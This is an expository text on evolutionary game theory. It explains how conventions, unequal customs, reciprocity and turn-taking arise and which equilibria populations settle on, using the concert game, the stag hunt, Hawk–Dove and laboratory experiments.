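The explanations so far start with players who already have a label or signal that they interpret in the same way, which arguably needs explaining too. One possible source is chance, which can create a difference between the players that they then remember. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) studies repeated coordination between players with identical preferences, who use precedents as focal points.

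Suppose two people want to choose the same one of two equally good options, but neither can tell which the other will pick. If each tosses a coin every round, they match half the time, so success takes two rounds on average. They can then repeat what worked, because their first success has made one option different from the other.

In the concert game, a first success also gives the friends different roles, because one insisted and the other gave way. Each would rather be the one who insisted, so both have a reason to hold out, as Fearon argued about states negotiating a treaty. If the friends will keep whatever arrangement first gets them to the same concert, and each evening matters 90% as much as the one before, there is an equilibrium where both behave alike. Each insists about 91% of the time until they meet, which takes about six evenings on average. This delay outweighs the chance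 of getting the preferred concert, so each can expect slightly less than a friend who gave way from the start to a partner who insisted.

Two artificial agents that start out alike can also learn different roles. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025), two agents learned by trial and error to cross to opposite sides of a symmetrical space without colliding. One learned to go straight ahead, and the other learned to step out of the way.

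Strangers can't rely on a shared history, but they may all be able to observe the same things around them. Morsky and Akçay (2019), in *Evolution of social norms and correlated equilibria*, asked whether such observations could replace a deliberately designed signal. In their model, a norm consists of an instruction for one's own behaviour and an expectation about the other player's. People follow a norm only if its instruction makes sense given its expectation, and they copy the beliefs of those who do well.

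In *How superstitions spread* (2019), Akçay describes a cyclist nearing a crossing who sees a black cat and takes it as a reason to stop. The cat has nothing to do with the traffic, but stopping can benefit the cyclist if it fits what the other cyclist at the crossing believes. Morsky and Akçay proved that a norm can be evolutionarily stable only if it is consistent, meaning that following its instruction is a best reply when the other player follows the same norm.

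This evolutionary account explains how people come to agree on one rule for responding to a signal, but it assumes that the signals they see are related. If one cyclist sees a cat and the other, independently, sees a cloud, no shared belief can ensure that exactly one of them stops. People must also interpret what they see in similar ways. Gintis argues in *Social norms as choreography* that norms work as correlating devices only among people with common priors, which are shared expectations about how events and actions go together. He attributes these expectations to a society's culture.

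### Which cue, and which way round

Many cues could settle fights over territory equally well. *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell, 2006) gives the example of a rule that whichever animal faces the sun retreats. Even if ownership is the cue, the rule can favor either side. In the simple Hawk–Dove game, a rule that owners give way to intruders is an ESS whenever the bourgeois strategy is. Yet animals of many species respect ownership, and biologists have had trouble explaining why the opposite rule is so rare.

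One explanation is that ownership does affect the contest a little. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that if an owner has more to lose than an intruder, a population that ignores roles will evolve to let owners win. The opposite rule, letting intruders win, would be stable once established, but evolution would not reach it from a population that ignores roles.

Kokko and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't need this difference. They argue that the value of a territory and the cost of fighting for it should depend on how the population behaves rather than being fixed. Where challenges are common, for example, a territory is worth less because its owner will probably lose it soon. In their model, whenever full respect for owners is stable, letting intruders win is stable too. But if everyone fights at first, the most likely result is complete or partial respect for ownership.

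How players meet can favor the opposite outcome. Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018), in *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, simulated agents that visited one another and learned separately how to behave as host and as visitor. When agents chose whom to visit at random, the convention of aggressive visitors and yielding hosts evolved as often as the reverse. When agents also learned whom to visit, they usually became aggressive as visitors and yielded as hosts. A host who tends to yield attracts more visitors, who learn that aggression works when visiting. Foley and colleagues compare the result to human norms about hosts and guests.

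### Why the disadvantaged side accepts

When Bach is the convention, a Stravinsky lover does better to follow it, since going to Stravinsky alone earns nothing. Stravinsky lovers as a group are also better off under this convention than in the mixed equilibrium, where everyone averages 2/3.

The disadvantaged side doesn't always gain in this way. In Oprea and colleagues' experiment, the Dove group could expect 3 under the convention, while the Hawk group got 15. In the mixture, everyone would have averaged 5. The students still moved towards the convention, because a student who resisted alone would have fallen from 3 to 0 without bringing back the mixture.

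But they gave way more reluctantly. Close to a convention, Hawk earned the favoured group 6 more than Dove, while Dove earned the other group only 3 more than Hawk. The concert game has the same two-to-one ratio, so holdouts on the losing side disappear half as fast as those on the winning side. In the two-group periods, the overall share of Hawks also jumped at the start and began to fall after 10 or 15 seconds. Oprea and colleagues suggest that the jump may have been a brief vendetta.

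Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, identified a case in which acceptance should break down altogether. When animals need a territory to breed, and territories last a long time and are rarely vacant, an animal that respects other owners will probably never breed, so it loses little by risking death in a fight. Grafen called this the desperado effect, and called a cue "divisive" if it puts some individuals on the losing side for life. Adult size can be divisive. A rule that favours older animals is not, because the young can expect to benefit from it later. Speckled wood butterflies may be able to respect ownership because the patches of sunlight they compete for keep disappearing and forming elsewhere.

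A permanent Bach convention disadvantages Stravinsky lovers, but it still gives them a payoff of 1 every evening, compared with 0 for holding out. The desperado effect arises only if giving way is worth almost nothing.

People may also object to the inequality itself. *Compromise or Alternation*, an experimental paper on coordination, reviews evidence that unequal payoffs make coordination less likely because players lean towards fairer but less efficient outcomes. A simple model of this resentment subtracts an amount k from the payoff of a Stravinsky lover who gives way. The Bach convention remains stable as long as k is less than 1, but the gain from giving way is only 1 − k, so holdouts disappear more slowly as resentment grows.

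## Which stable outcome a population settles on, and who gains

Under the replicator equation, a population that has reached a convention stays there. But in real populations, people make mistakes, experiment and copy others who were merely lucky, and if enough of them do so at once, the population can move from one stable outcome to another. How easily a population leaves an outcome depends mostly on the payoffs if all the players rank the outcomes alike. If two groups rank them differently, it also depends on how large the groups are, how fast they learn and who deviates from the convention.

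### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways of choosing between equilibria. One is to choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, which gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. In the stag hunt, this is the equilibrium where both players hunt stag, and each gets 4 instead of 3.

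Risk dominance depends on how much a player loses by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. A hunter who leaves mutual stag hunting loses 1 (4 − 3), and a hunter who leaves mutual hare hunting loses 3 (3 − 0). The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses. Here that is hare hunting, whose product is 9, compared with 1 for stag hunting. When both players face the same payoff table, this test always agrees with the simpler one used earlier, in which hare earns 3 and stag earns 2 against a partner equally likely to hunt either animal.

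Harsanyi and Selten held that rational players should choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium when it differs from the risk-dominant one. Harsanyi later changed his mind and relied on risk dominance.

Neither criterion selects an equilibrium in the concert game. When both friends go to Bach, the Bach lover would lose 2 by leaving and the Stravinsky lover would lose 1, so the product of their losses is 2. The product is also 2 when both go to Stravinsky. And neither equilibrium is better for both friends.

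### Counting mistakes

The ESS test considers one small invasion. Foster and Young, in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (1990), considered a population that random shocks keep disturbing. They called a state stochastically stable if, roughly, the population still spends a substantial share of its time there when the shocks become very small. Kandori, Mailath and Rob, in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), and Young, in a separate paper that year, applied this idea to players who usually choose a best reply to what others have been doing but occasionally choose something else by mistake. If a game has two stable states, the method counts the mistakes needed to leave each one.

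Suppose 20 hunters each hunt with all the others in turn, and everyone hunts stag. If four of them switch to hare by mistake, each remaining stag hunter still has 15 stag hunters among 19 partners. Their average payoff is 60/19, or about 3.2, which is more than the 3 they would get from hunting hare. A fifth mistake lowers it to 56/19, or about 2.9, so the rest switch to hare too. If everyone starts out hunting hare, it takes 15 mistakes to move the group to stag, because hunting stag is better only when more than three quarters of a hunter's partners do it.

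If each hunter errs 5% of the time, independently of the others, five or more err in the same period about once in 400 periods, and fifteen or more about once in three million billion. For an error rate ε, these probabilities are roughly proportional to ε⁵ and ε¹⁵, so the ratio between them grows as errors become rarer. All-hare is therefore the only stochastically stable state. In large populations playing games like this one, the method always selects the risk-dominant strategy, because that strategy has the larger basin of attraction.

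### A lone newcomer in a finite population

Players who imitate don't need to work out best replies, but chance affects whom they meet and copy. A common model is the Fermi rule, which Ogbo and colleagues use in their study of coordination. A player with payoff $f_A$ looks at another player with payoff $f_B$ and adopts that player's strategy with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)}}.$$

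The number β is the strength of selection. If β is 0, the player copies half the time whatever the payoffs. If β is large, the player almost always copies someone who earns more and almost never copies someone who earns less.

In a finite population with no new strategies, this copying ends with everyone doing the same thing. The fixation probability of a strategy is the chance that it takes over after starting with a single player. In a population of N, a strategy that makes no difference to payoffs has a fixation probability of 1/N, so selection favours a newcomer if its probability is higher than that. Under the Fermi rule, the fixation probability is

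$$\rho = \left[1+\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} e^{-\beta(\Delta_1+\Delta_2+\dots+\Delta_k)}\right]^{-1},$$

where $\Delta_j$ is how much more the newcomer's strategy earns than the old one when j players use it.

Martin Nowak and colleagues found a test for this in 2004, called the one-third rule. When selection is weak and the population is large, selection favours a single newcomer if the new strategy would earn more than the old one when a third of the players use it. In the formula, $\Delta_1$ appears in every term of the sum, $\Delta_2$ in all but one, and so on, so the payoffs matter most while the newcomers are still few. If each stage is weighted by how often it appears, the average share of newcomers is one third. The payoff difference changes linearly with that share, so its weighted average equals its value at one third.

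In the stag hunt, a lone hare hunter among stag hunters passes the one-third test. When one third of the population hunts hare, stag earns 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7, and hare earns 3. A lone stag hunter among hare hunters fails the test, because when one third of the population hunts stag, stag earns only about 1.3 and hare still earns 3. Weak selection therefore favours hare replacing stag even though all-stag is an ESS, as Taylor and Nowak warned can happen.

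With 20 hunters and β = 0.1, the formula gives a lone hare hunter a 6.5% chance of taking over, compared with 5% for a strategy that has no effect on payoffs. A lone stag hunter's chance is 0.8%. If newcomers are rare and appear equally often in both states, the population spends about 89% of its time hunting hare.

Stronger selection changes one of these conclusions. With β = 1, a lone hare hunter's chance of taking over falls to 2.8%, below the 5% expected by chance, because it starts at a disadvantage, which now matters more. But a lone stag hunter's chance falls to about 2 in 100 billion, so the population hunts hare nearly all the time. The one-third rule concerns whether a newcomer does better than chance, whereas risk dominance concerns which takeover is more likely.

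### Why the kind of mistake matters

The calculations so far assume that players make mistakes equally often in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996) questioned this in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*. If mistakes represent experiments, people stuck in the worse equilibrium have much more reason to make them than people who already earn the most the game offers.

Bergin and Lipman's example is a game in which two players earn 8 each if both choose the first action and 6 each if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the one who chose the first action gets 0 and the other gets 4. The second action is risk dominant. If everyone is choosing it, 60% of the population must switch by mistake before the rest do better by switching too, compared with 40% if everyone is choosing the first. Bergin and Lipman let players err with probability ε when the second action is common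 but with the smaller probability $\varepsilon^a$ when the first is. In a large population, if a is greater than 3/2 (60% divided by 40%), the population spends nearly all its time at the better equilibrium.

The same change works in the stag hunt, but the difference in error rates has to be larger. Leaving all-stag takes five mistakes and leaving all-hare takes 15, so a must be greater than 3. If hare hunters try stag 5% of the time, contented stag hunters would have to try hare less than once in 8,000 times. Halving the stag hunters' error rate would not change the long-run prediction, which depends on how fast the two rates fall towards zero.

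Bergin and Lipman proved more generally that a suitable choice of error rates can produce any long-run outcome that is possible without mistakes. They concluded that anyone who uses mistakes to predict an outcome needs to explain why people make them, and they did not argue for any particular rates.

The outcome also depends on what players do between mistakes. In 1996, Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo studied players who meet one random partner each period and then copy whichever strategy earned more on average. Two stag hunters who appear by mistake in an all-hare population may meet. They then earn 4 each while everyone else earns 3, so the whole population copies them. Two mistakes are therefore enough to leave all-hare. Leaving all-stag still takes five mistakes in a population of 20, even if every hare hunter meets a stag hunter and so lowers the stag hunters' average. Under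 this rule, stag hunting is the stochastically stable outcome.

Reaching the stochastically stable outcome can also take a very long time. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, pointed out that when a large population mixes evenly, past events mostly determine what people do over any realistic period. With 100 hunters instead of 20, leaving all-stag takes 25 simultaneous mistakes, which happens about once in 55 billion periods at an error rate of 5%. *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games* shows more generally that the time needed to come close to an equilibrium can grow exponentially with population size, even in games with very simple payoffs. Stochastic stability is therefore a prediction about small populations or very long periods, unless people interact mainly with a few neighbours, which can make change much faster.

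### The minimum-effort experiments

In the laboratory, groups can slide into a bad equilibrium within minutes. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published the best-known demonstration in 1990. In each of seven sessions, 14 to 16 students chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. Each student's payoff in dollars was

$$0.60 + 0.20 \times (\text{lowest number in the group}) - 0.10 \times (\text{own number}).$$

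Each student's number is like a level of effort on a shared task whose result depends on the lowest effort. If everyone chooses 7, each student earns $1.30. If everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. Any number is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, because going higher alone costs a student 10 cents a step, while going lower alone saves 10 cents a step but loses 20. All the students rank the seven equilibria the same way, so they have nothing to bargain over.

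In the first period, about a third of the students chose 7, but the lowest number in every session was 4 or less. After each period, the students learned the lowest number, and many then reduced their own. By the fourth period, the lowest number in every session was 1, and it stayed there. In the tenth and last period, 72% chose 1.

A little distrust is enough to cause this. Suppose each of the 14 other students independently chooses 7 with 95% probability and otherwise chooses 1. The chance that all of them choose 7 is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%. Choosing 7 earns $1.30 if they do and $0.10 if they don't, so it averages slightly less than the $0.70 that choosing 1 guarantees. With only one partner, who also chooses 7 with 95% probability, choosing 7 is much better.

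Other versions of the experiment support this explanation. When Van Huyck and colleagues removed the cost of choosing a high number, nearly everyone came to choose 7. When they put students in fixed pairs, 12 of 14 pairs reached 7 and stayed there. The large groups failed, even though their members had identical interests, because each member had to rely on so many others.

### Bargaining by precedent

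When players want different outcomes, payoff dominance no longer helps predict whose preferred outcome the population will settle on. Young studied this problem in a 1993 model of bargaining. Members of two groups, such as landlords and tenants, meet in random pairs and each demand a share of a crop. Each receives their demand if the two add up to no more than the whole crop, and nothing otherwise. Before making a demand, each person looks at a sample of past deals and, apart from occasional mistakes, chooses the best reply to them.

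Suppose the custom gives landlords a share x, and a few tenants begin to demand slightly more than their share of 1 − x, by an amount δ. A landlord samples m past deals and finds this higher demand in i of them. The landlord then expects to earn x(1 − i/m) by holding out for x, and can earn x − δ for certain by settling for less, so the landlord gives in once i reaches mδ/x. By the same reasoning, a tenant who samples n deals gives in once nδ/(1 − x) of them include a landlord demanding δ more than x.

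The custom is hardest to upset when these two numbers are equal, which means that

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{m}{n}.$$

If landlords look at twice as many past deals as tenants do, the long-run custom gives them two thirds of the crop. The better-informed group gains because a short run of unusual demands has less effect on its expectations. If both groups look at the same number of deals, they split the crop equally. Both results assume that people care only about the average size of their share. A group that dislikes risk gives in sooner and ends up with less.

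Young later extended the method to contracts in general. As Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) describe this result in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, evolution favours efficient contracts that give the worse-off side the largest possible share of the most it could get under any available contract. Suppose the two friends could also go to a jazz concert together, which each would value at 1.6. A Bach or Stravinsky convention gives one of them only half of their best possible payoff, while a jazz convention gives both 80%, so jazz is the stochastically stable choice.

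This prediction is reassuring, but it depends on who makes the mistakes. In a population of 100 Bach lovers and 100 Stravinsky lovers who all go to Bach, a Stravinsky lover will switch to the other concert once more than a third of the Bach lovers go there, and a Bach lover will switch once more than two thirds of the Stravinsky lovers do. The easiest way to end the Bach convention is therefore for 34 Bach lovers, who benefit from it, to go to Stravinsky by mistake.

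### When deviation is deliberate

Hwang and colleagues found this implausible as history, since unequal customs usually end because people on the losing side defy them. A laboratory experiment by Lim and Neary, which Hwang and colleagues cite, is consistent with this. Participants departed from their best reply 2.25% of the time when it was the option they preferred, and 20.85% of the time when it was not.

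In the model by Hwang and colleagues, people deviate towards the custom their own group prefers with probability ε, and towards the other custom with probability $\varepsilon^\iota$, which is smaller when ι is greater than 1. Deviations are random if ι is 1, and practically all of them are deliberate if ι is very large.

The change can reverse the effect of group size. Suppose there are 100 Bach lovers but only 20 Stravinsky lovers, and everyone is equally likely to meet any member of the other group. The fewest deviations that can end each convention are as follows:

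| | Random mistakes | Deliberate deviation only |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone goes to Bach** | 14 Stravinsky lovers | 14 Stravinsky lovers |
| **Everyone goes to Stravinsky** | 7 Stravinsky lovers | 67 Bach lovers |

When people deviate by random mistake, the Bach convention is harder to leave, which benefits the larger group. A few mistakes are a large fraction of a small group, so the smaller group keeps abandoning its own favourite by accident. When people deviate deliberately, the Stravinsky convention is much harder to leave. Fourteen Stravinsky lovers defying the Bach convention are enough to make the Bach lovers switch, but 67 Bach lovers would have to defy the Stravinsky convention at about the same time to end it.

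Hwang and colleagues use this to explain how an unequal and wasteful custom can persist. Suppose a rich person and a poor person each get 3 under an equal contract, while an unequal contract gives the rich person 4 and the poor person 1. If they insist on different contracts, both get nothing. The equal contract has the larger total (6 against 5) and is also risk dominant (3 × 3 against 4 × 1). When the two groups are the same size, the equal contract is stochastically stable even if all deviations are deliberate.

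To end the unequal contract, 4/7 of the poor must demand the equal one. To end the equal contract, 3/4 of the rich must demand the unequal one. With 100 rich and 200 poor people, that means 115 of the poor but only 75 of the rich, so the unequal contract becomes the stable one. With these payoffs, this happens once the poor outnumber the rich by more than about 1.3 to 1, provided ι is greater than 3. If ι is smaller, the rich abandon the unequal contract by accident too often for it to last.

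Large groups are at a disadvantage in the model because every person deviates independently at the same rate. A small group is more likely to have an unusually large fraction of its members deviate at once, just as 7 heads in 10 coin tosses is more likely than 70 in 100. This differs from free riding, in which each member of a large group leaves the effort to others. Deviating less often has the same effect in the model as being more numerous, so a large group can make up for its size if its members deviate more often or coordinate. The independence assumption leaves out the organisation on which many social movements depend.

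Hwang and colleagues discuss segregated seating on buses in the American South, which a white passenger could in principle have disrupted as easily as a Black passenger by ignoring it. They also discuss the use of pronouns to mark rank, such as *tu* and *vous* in French. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2017), in *The Evolution of Egalitarian Sociolinguistic Conventions*, describe this as the norm in many Indo-European languages for at least 500 years, despite repeated challenges from egalitarians. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2024) apply a later version of their theory to wages and find that a convention of low pay, set by employers with power over the labour market, can survive individual acts of defiance by workers.

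### Living with both conventions

In these models, people meet only members of the other group. In the language game that Philip Neary introduced in 2012, people also meet members of their own group. Each group prefers a different language, and each person must use the same language with everyone. This allows a third kind of stable outcome, in which each group speaks the language it prefers.

In the concert game, a person gets 2 for matching someone in the preferred language, 1 for matching in the other language and 0 for a mismatch. Speaking the preferred language is the better choice if more than a third of the people one meets speak it. In a population of 120, a minority of 20 cannot keep its language even if all its members speak it, but a minority of 50 can. The minority of 50 is still more likely to lose its language than the majority is, because the rest of the minority will switch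 if 10 members speak the other language by mistake, whereas it would take 30 such mistakes to make the majority switch.

Strong preferences can make up for small numbers. If the minority values its own language at 4 instead of 2, speaking it is worthwhile for its members when only a fifth of the people they meet do the same. It would then take 26 mistakes to tip the minority of 50, nearly as many as the majority's 30. Neary found that the long-run outcome depends on group size, strength of preference, and how quickly each group responds to what others are doing.

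### Fast and slow learners

Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, argued that in mutualisms, where two species benefit each other, the slower-evolving species can get the larger share of the benefits. Because it is slow to change, its partner has to adapt to it. In the Red Queen effect, by contrast, a host that evolves faster than its parasite has an advantage.

In the concert game, for example, suppose that Stravinsky lovers learn faster than Bach lovers, and that 80% of each group insists at first. This is above the balance point of two thirds, so accommodating gives a higher payoff and both groups start to give way, the Stravinsky lovers faster. Once fewer than two thirds of the Stravinsky lovers insist, insisting again gives the Bach lovers a higher payoff, and the population settles on the Bach convention, which favors the slower learners.

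Now suppose only half of each group insists at first. Insisting has the higher payoff, and the Stravinsky lovers take it up faster. The share of them who insist passes two thirds first, so the Bach lovers begin to give way, and the population settles on the Stravinsky convention. Adapting faster helps a group if insisting has the higher payoff at the start, but hurts it if giving way does.

Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, describe Bergstrom and Lachmann's game with a payoff k for each player when both accommodate. For a population evolving by the replicator equation, the slower side reaches its favourite outcome from more than half of all starting points only if k is greater than 1. A larger k makes accommodating more attractive and lowers the balance point, to one half at k = 1 and one third at k = 1.5, so there are more starting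 points from which both sides move towards giving way. In the concert game, where k = 0, the faster side does better overall.

Veller and colleagues then added chance and rare mutations, and found that if k is small, a larger population or stronger selection helps a group in the short run but harms it in the long run. Differences in generation time or mutation rate have no effect in the long run. The payoffs suggest a reason for the long-run harm. Under a Bach convention, a Stravinsky lover who insists loses 1, while a Bach lover who accommodates loses 2, so a convention usually breaks down when insisting spreads by luck through the disadvantaged group. Such luck is more common in a small group, or in one where payoffs have little influence on who is copied. Once both groups insist, the group with stronger selection is also more likely to give way.

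Small groups therefore gain in this model, but they lose when 34 people out of 100 can tip a convention by making random mistakes at the same time. Errors are unintentional in both models, but only one model makes errors rarer when they lose more payoff. This difference supports Bergin and Lipman's view that the source of the errors needs explaining. Unequal stakes can also change who gains. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, found that a difference in the two species' payoffs or in their numbers of partners can turn one effect into the other.

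### How minorities can lose without prejudice

Among people, a minority may learn faster simply because it is a minority. If one person in ten belongs to it and people meet at random, minority members meet the majority in 90% of their encounters, while majority members meet the minority in 10% of theirs. Minority members therefore get nine times as much practice in dealing with the other group.

The philosopher Cailin O'Connor studied the consequences in *The Cultural Red King Effect* (2017), building on work by Justin Bruner. In a typical version of these models, two people divide 10 units, and each can demand 4, 5 or 6. If their demands total more than 10, both get nothing. People remember which group a partner belongs to and can learn to treat the two groups differently. The groups do not differ in skill, power or hostility.

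Suppose everyone starts by making the three demands equally often. Demanding 4 always succeeds and earns 4. Demanding 5 succeeds two thirds of the time and earns about 3.3, and demanding 6 succeeds one third of the time and earns 2. The minority quickly learns to demand 4 from the majority, before the majority has changed its behaviour much. When the majority does start to learn, demanding 6 from the minority earns the most. The groups settle on a convention in which the majority gets 6 and the minority gets 4, and no member of the minority can gain by demanding more alone.

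The outcome depends on the size of the stakes. If the possible demands are 1, 5 and 9, demanding 5 earns the most at the start, with an average of 3.3 compared with 3 for demanding 9 and 1 for demanding 1. The minority, which learns faster, settles on 5, and the majority's best reply is also 5. In the concert game, insisting earns the most if everyone starts by choosing at random, so the minority is more likely to get its way. Being the smaller group is a disadvantage in these models when the modest option is safe and has a reasonably good payoff.

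O'Connor found that several features of real societies make the disadvantage worse. Institutional memory lets majority members draw on their group's past experience, which makes their behaviour slower to change. A preference for dealing with one's own group means that majority members meet the minority even less often. Existing norms of discrimination also add to the disadvantage. The models show that an unequal convention can arise even when people start with equal treatment and equal ability, but they do not establish that any particular inequality arose this way, since prejudice and power can produce the same divisions.

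## Repetition, reciprocity and taking turns

Two players who are likely to meet again can each base their choices on what the other did before. In the donation game, this can sustain helping, because a player who refuses to help today may not get help tomorrow. In the concert game, where there is no such refusal to punish, repetition helps because it lets the friends take turns.

### Tit-for-tat in the donation game

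Suppose that after each round, two players play another with probability w, so they play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Taylor and Nowak compare defectors, who never help, with reciprocators, who play tit-for-tat by helping in the first round and then copying their partner's previous move. Two reciprocators help each other in every round, while a reciprocator who meets a defector helps only in the first.

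Adding up the payoffs over all rounds gives a new table:

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Play tit-for-tat** | R/(1 − w) | S + wP/(1 − w) |
| **Always defect** | T + wP/(1 − w) | P/(1 − w) |

A defector among reciprocators gains T − R in the first round and loses R − P in every later one. Tit-for-tat therefore withstands defectors if

$$w > \frac{T-R}{T-P},$$

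which is 1/3 with the payoffs used here. Defection is stable whatever the value of w, because a lone reciprocator among defectors gets S instead of P in the first round and never makes up the loss. People do respond to w. *Playing Against the Machine*, a 2026 study of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, describes it as the strongest influence on human cooperation in repeated games.

With w = 2/3, players meet for three rounds on average, and the table becomes:

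| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Play tit-for-tat** | 6 | −1 |
| **Always defect** | 3 | 0 |

If x is the share of tit-for-tat players, tit-for-tat earns 7x − 1 and defecting earns 3x, so tit-for-tat takes over if its share starts above 1/4 and dies out if it starts below. The difference between the two payoffs is 4x − 1, compared with 4x − 3 in the stag hunt. Reciprocity has turned the donation game into a coordination problem in which everyone prefers mutual cooperation, which with these payoffs also has the larger basin of attraction.

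For other values of w, the border between the basins lies at (1 − w)/2w, which falls to about 6% when w is 0.9. More repetition therefore makes reciprocity easier to start under the replicator equation, but the border never reaches zero, so a tiny enough minority always fails. In a finite population, chance can help reciprocity start. By the one-third rule, weak selection favours a single reciprocator in a large population of defectors once w is above 3/5.

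Reputation can have the same effect as repetition when people rarely meet the same partner twice. In Taylor and Nowak's model of indirect reciprocity, a reciprocator helps everyone except those known to be defectors, and q is the chance of knowing a partner's reputation. Two reciprocators get R each, and two defectors get P each. When a reciprocator meets a defector, the reciprocator gets (1 − q)S + qP on average and the defector gets (1 − q)T + qP. Dividing all four payoffs by 1 − q produces the first table above, with q in place of w. Dividing every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change which strategy does better, so the threshold for q is also 1/3, and at q = 2/3 the border is again a quarter.

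The table has only two strategies, and adding a third, unconditional helping, can undermine the good outcome. Without defectors, unconditional helpers earn as much as reciprocators, so tit-for-tat ties with them in both parts of the ESS test. Unconditional helpers can therefore become common by chance, and defectors can then exploit them.

Mistakes also disrupt reciprocity. If one of two reciprocators accidentally fails to help, the other retaliates in the next round, the first then retaliates for that, and they keep alternating, with only one helping in each round. Each averages 1 per round instead of 2 until another mistake breaks the pattern.

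Some rules let players recover from mistakes, but both players may need to use the same rule. Under the "all-or-none" rules, a player helps only if both players acted alike in each of the last k rounds. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found in *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (2025) that cooperation can fall almost to zero when two such players have different values of k. If one player has k = 1 and the other has k = 2, both defect after a mistake. They have then acted alike for one round, so the first player helps again but the second does not. This mismatch makes both defect in the next round, and the cycle repeats. The player with k = 1 loses half a point per round on average.

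Zhang and colleagues propose a more tolerant rule. Each player keeps a tally that rises when the two act alike and falls when they don't, except that a mismatch at the maximum resets it to zero. A player helps only when their tally is at its maximum. Players with different maximums still cooperate at high rates. So players who reciprocate may still need to coordinate on which reciprocal rule to use, and some rules make this much easier than others.

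### Cooperation as equilibrium selection

Tit-for-tat and constant defection are only two of the possible equilibria of a repeated game. The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it, describes the average payoffs that equilibria can produce. If players are patient enough and likely enough to meet again, some equilibrium yields any average payoffs they could reach in the game, provided that each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. In the donation game, a player can always secure at least 0 by never helping, so any reachable pair of positive payoffs qualifies.

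This abundance of equilibria makes prediction difficult, as Prisbrey (1993) observed in *A Bounded Rationality, Evolutionary Model for Behavior in Two Person Reciprocity Games*. Others think it helps explain what cooperation is. People who live together meet repeatedly, so the games that matter to them are repeated games, which have cooperative equilibria that even selfish players will keep to. This leaves open why a population reaches one equilibrium and not another. Binmore argued along these lines in *Natural Justice* (2005), where he treats the human sense of fairness as something that evolved to help groups settle on one of many equilibria. Skyrms made a similar point in *The Stag Hunt*, observing that repetition turns the problem of the Prisoner's Dilemma into the problem of the stag hunt.

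This view holds only if w or q is high enough. When both are below the threshold, as between strangers who will never meet again and know nothing of each other, defection is the only stable outcome of the two-strategy game, so there is no problem of selecting among several stable outcomes.

Even where it applies, it combines two different tasks. A population of defectors has to reach an outcome that every member would prefer, but the first to reciprocate lose by doing so. The two friends can easily see the good outcomes, but they have to agree on one, and each gains from holding out for a different one.

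The two tasks can also occur together, because repetition creates disputed outcomes in the donation game too. Suppose Ann helps Ben in every round, while Ben helps Ann only in every other round. Ann's payoff averages 0.5 per round and Ben's averages 2.5. If there is an 80% chance of another round, and each would stop helping for good if the other broke the pattern, neither gains by breaking it. No other arrangement is better for both. Ann would prefer full mutual help, which gives them 2 each, but Ben would not. Both want to escape defection, but the terms are open to bargaining, much as Fearon argued about treaties.

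### Repeating the concert game

When the friends attend the same concert, neither gains by leaving, so they need no threat to keep them there. Tit-for-tat doesn't help much in getting them there either. If one friend insists and the other accommodates on the first evening, they meet, and by copying each other's last action they swap roles every evening after that, so each averages 1.5. But if both insist or both accommodate on the first evening, they repeat the same actions and never meet. Copying the other's choice of concert is no better, because friends who start at different concerts swap concerts every evening and never meet.

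Alternating after a mistake halves the payoffs of two reciprocators, but alternating is the best that two friends can do if they want equal shares. For the friends, a mistake ends the alternation. If the one whose turn it is to give way insists by accident, tit-for-tat locks both into insisting.

Lau and Mui (2005), in *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems*, analysed a strategy that avoids the lock. Each player chooses at random, with a fixed probability of insisting, until the two first coordinate. After that, each copies the other's previous move. In a later version, the players return to choosing at random after any mismatch.

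Alternation needs much less support than tit-for-tat does in the donation game. On a turn that favours the other player, giving way yields a higher payoff than insisting, even if the two never meet again. Accordingly, Lau and Mui (2011) found in *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry* that turn-taking is an equilibrium of such games for players with any degree of patience. Alternation also survives a known final round, which can undermine reciprocity in the donation game through backward induction: nobody has a reason to help in the final round, which removes the reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the start.

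A pair of fishing spots can fall on either side of this divide, depending on what the spots are worth. In an example that Lau and Mui take from research on shared resources, two fishermen choose between a good spot and a bad one, and split the catch if they choose the same spot. If the spots are worth 3 and 2, a fisherman on his bad turn gets 2 by keeping to the rotation and 1.5 by crowding into the good spot, so the rotation is self-enforcing. If they are worth 5 and 2, he gets 2.5 by crowding in, so the rotation needs a threat to sustain it. If one breach would end the rotation permanently, it holds only when each fisherman values the next day at least a fifth as much as the current one. Fishermen in Turkey do rotate spots, and farmers in Spain and the Philippines rotate irrigation water.

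### Who goes first

Taking turns makes it much less important who gets the first good turn, though the friends still have to settle it. Suppose, as before, that each evening matters 90% as much as the previous one. If the first meeting fixes the arrangement for good, the friend who gets their way averages 2 per evening and the one who gives way averages 1. If they alternate, the friend who goes first averages about 1.53 and the other about 1.47.

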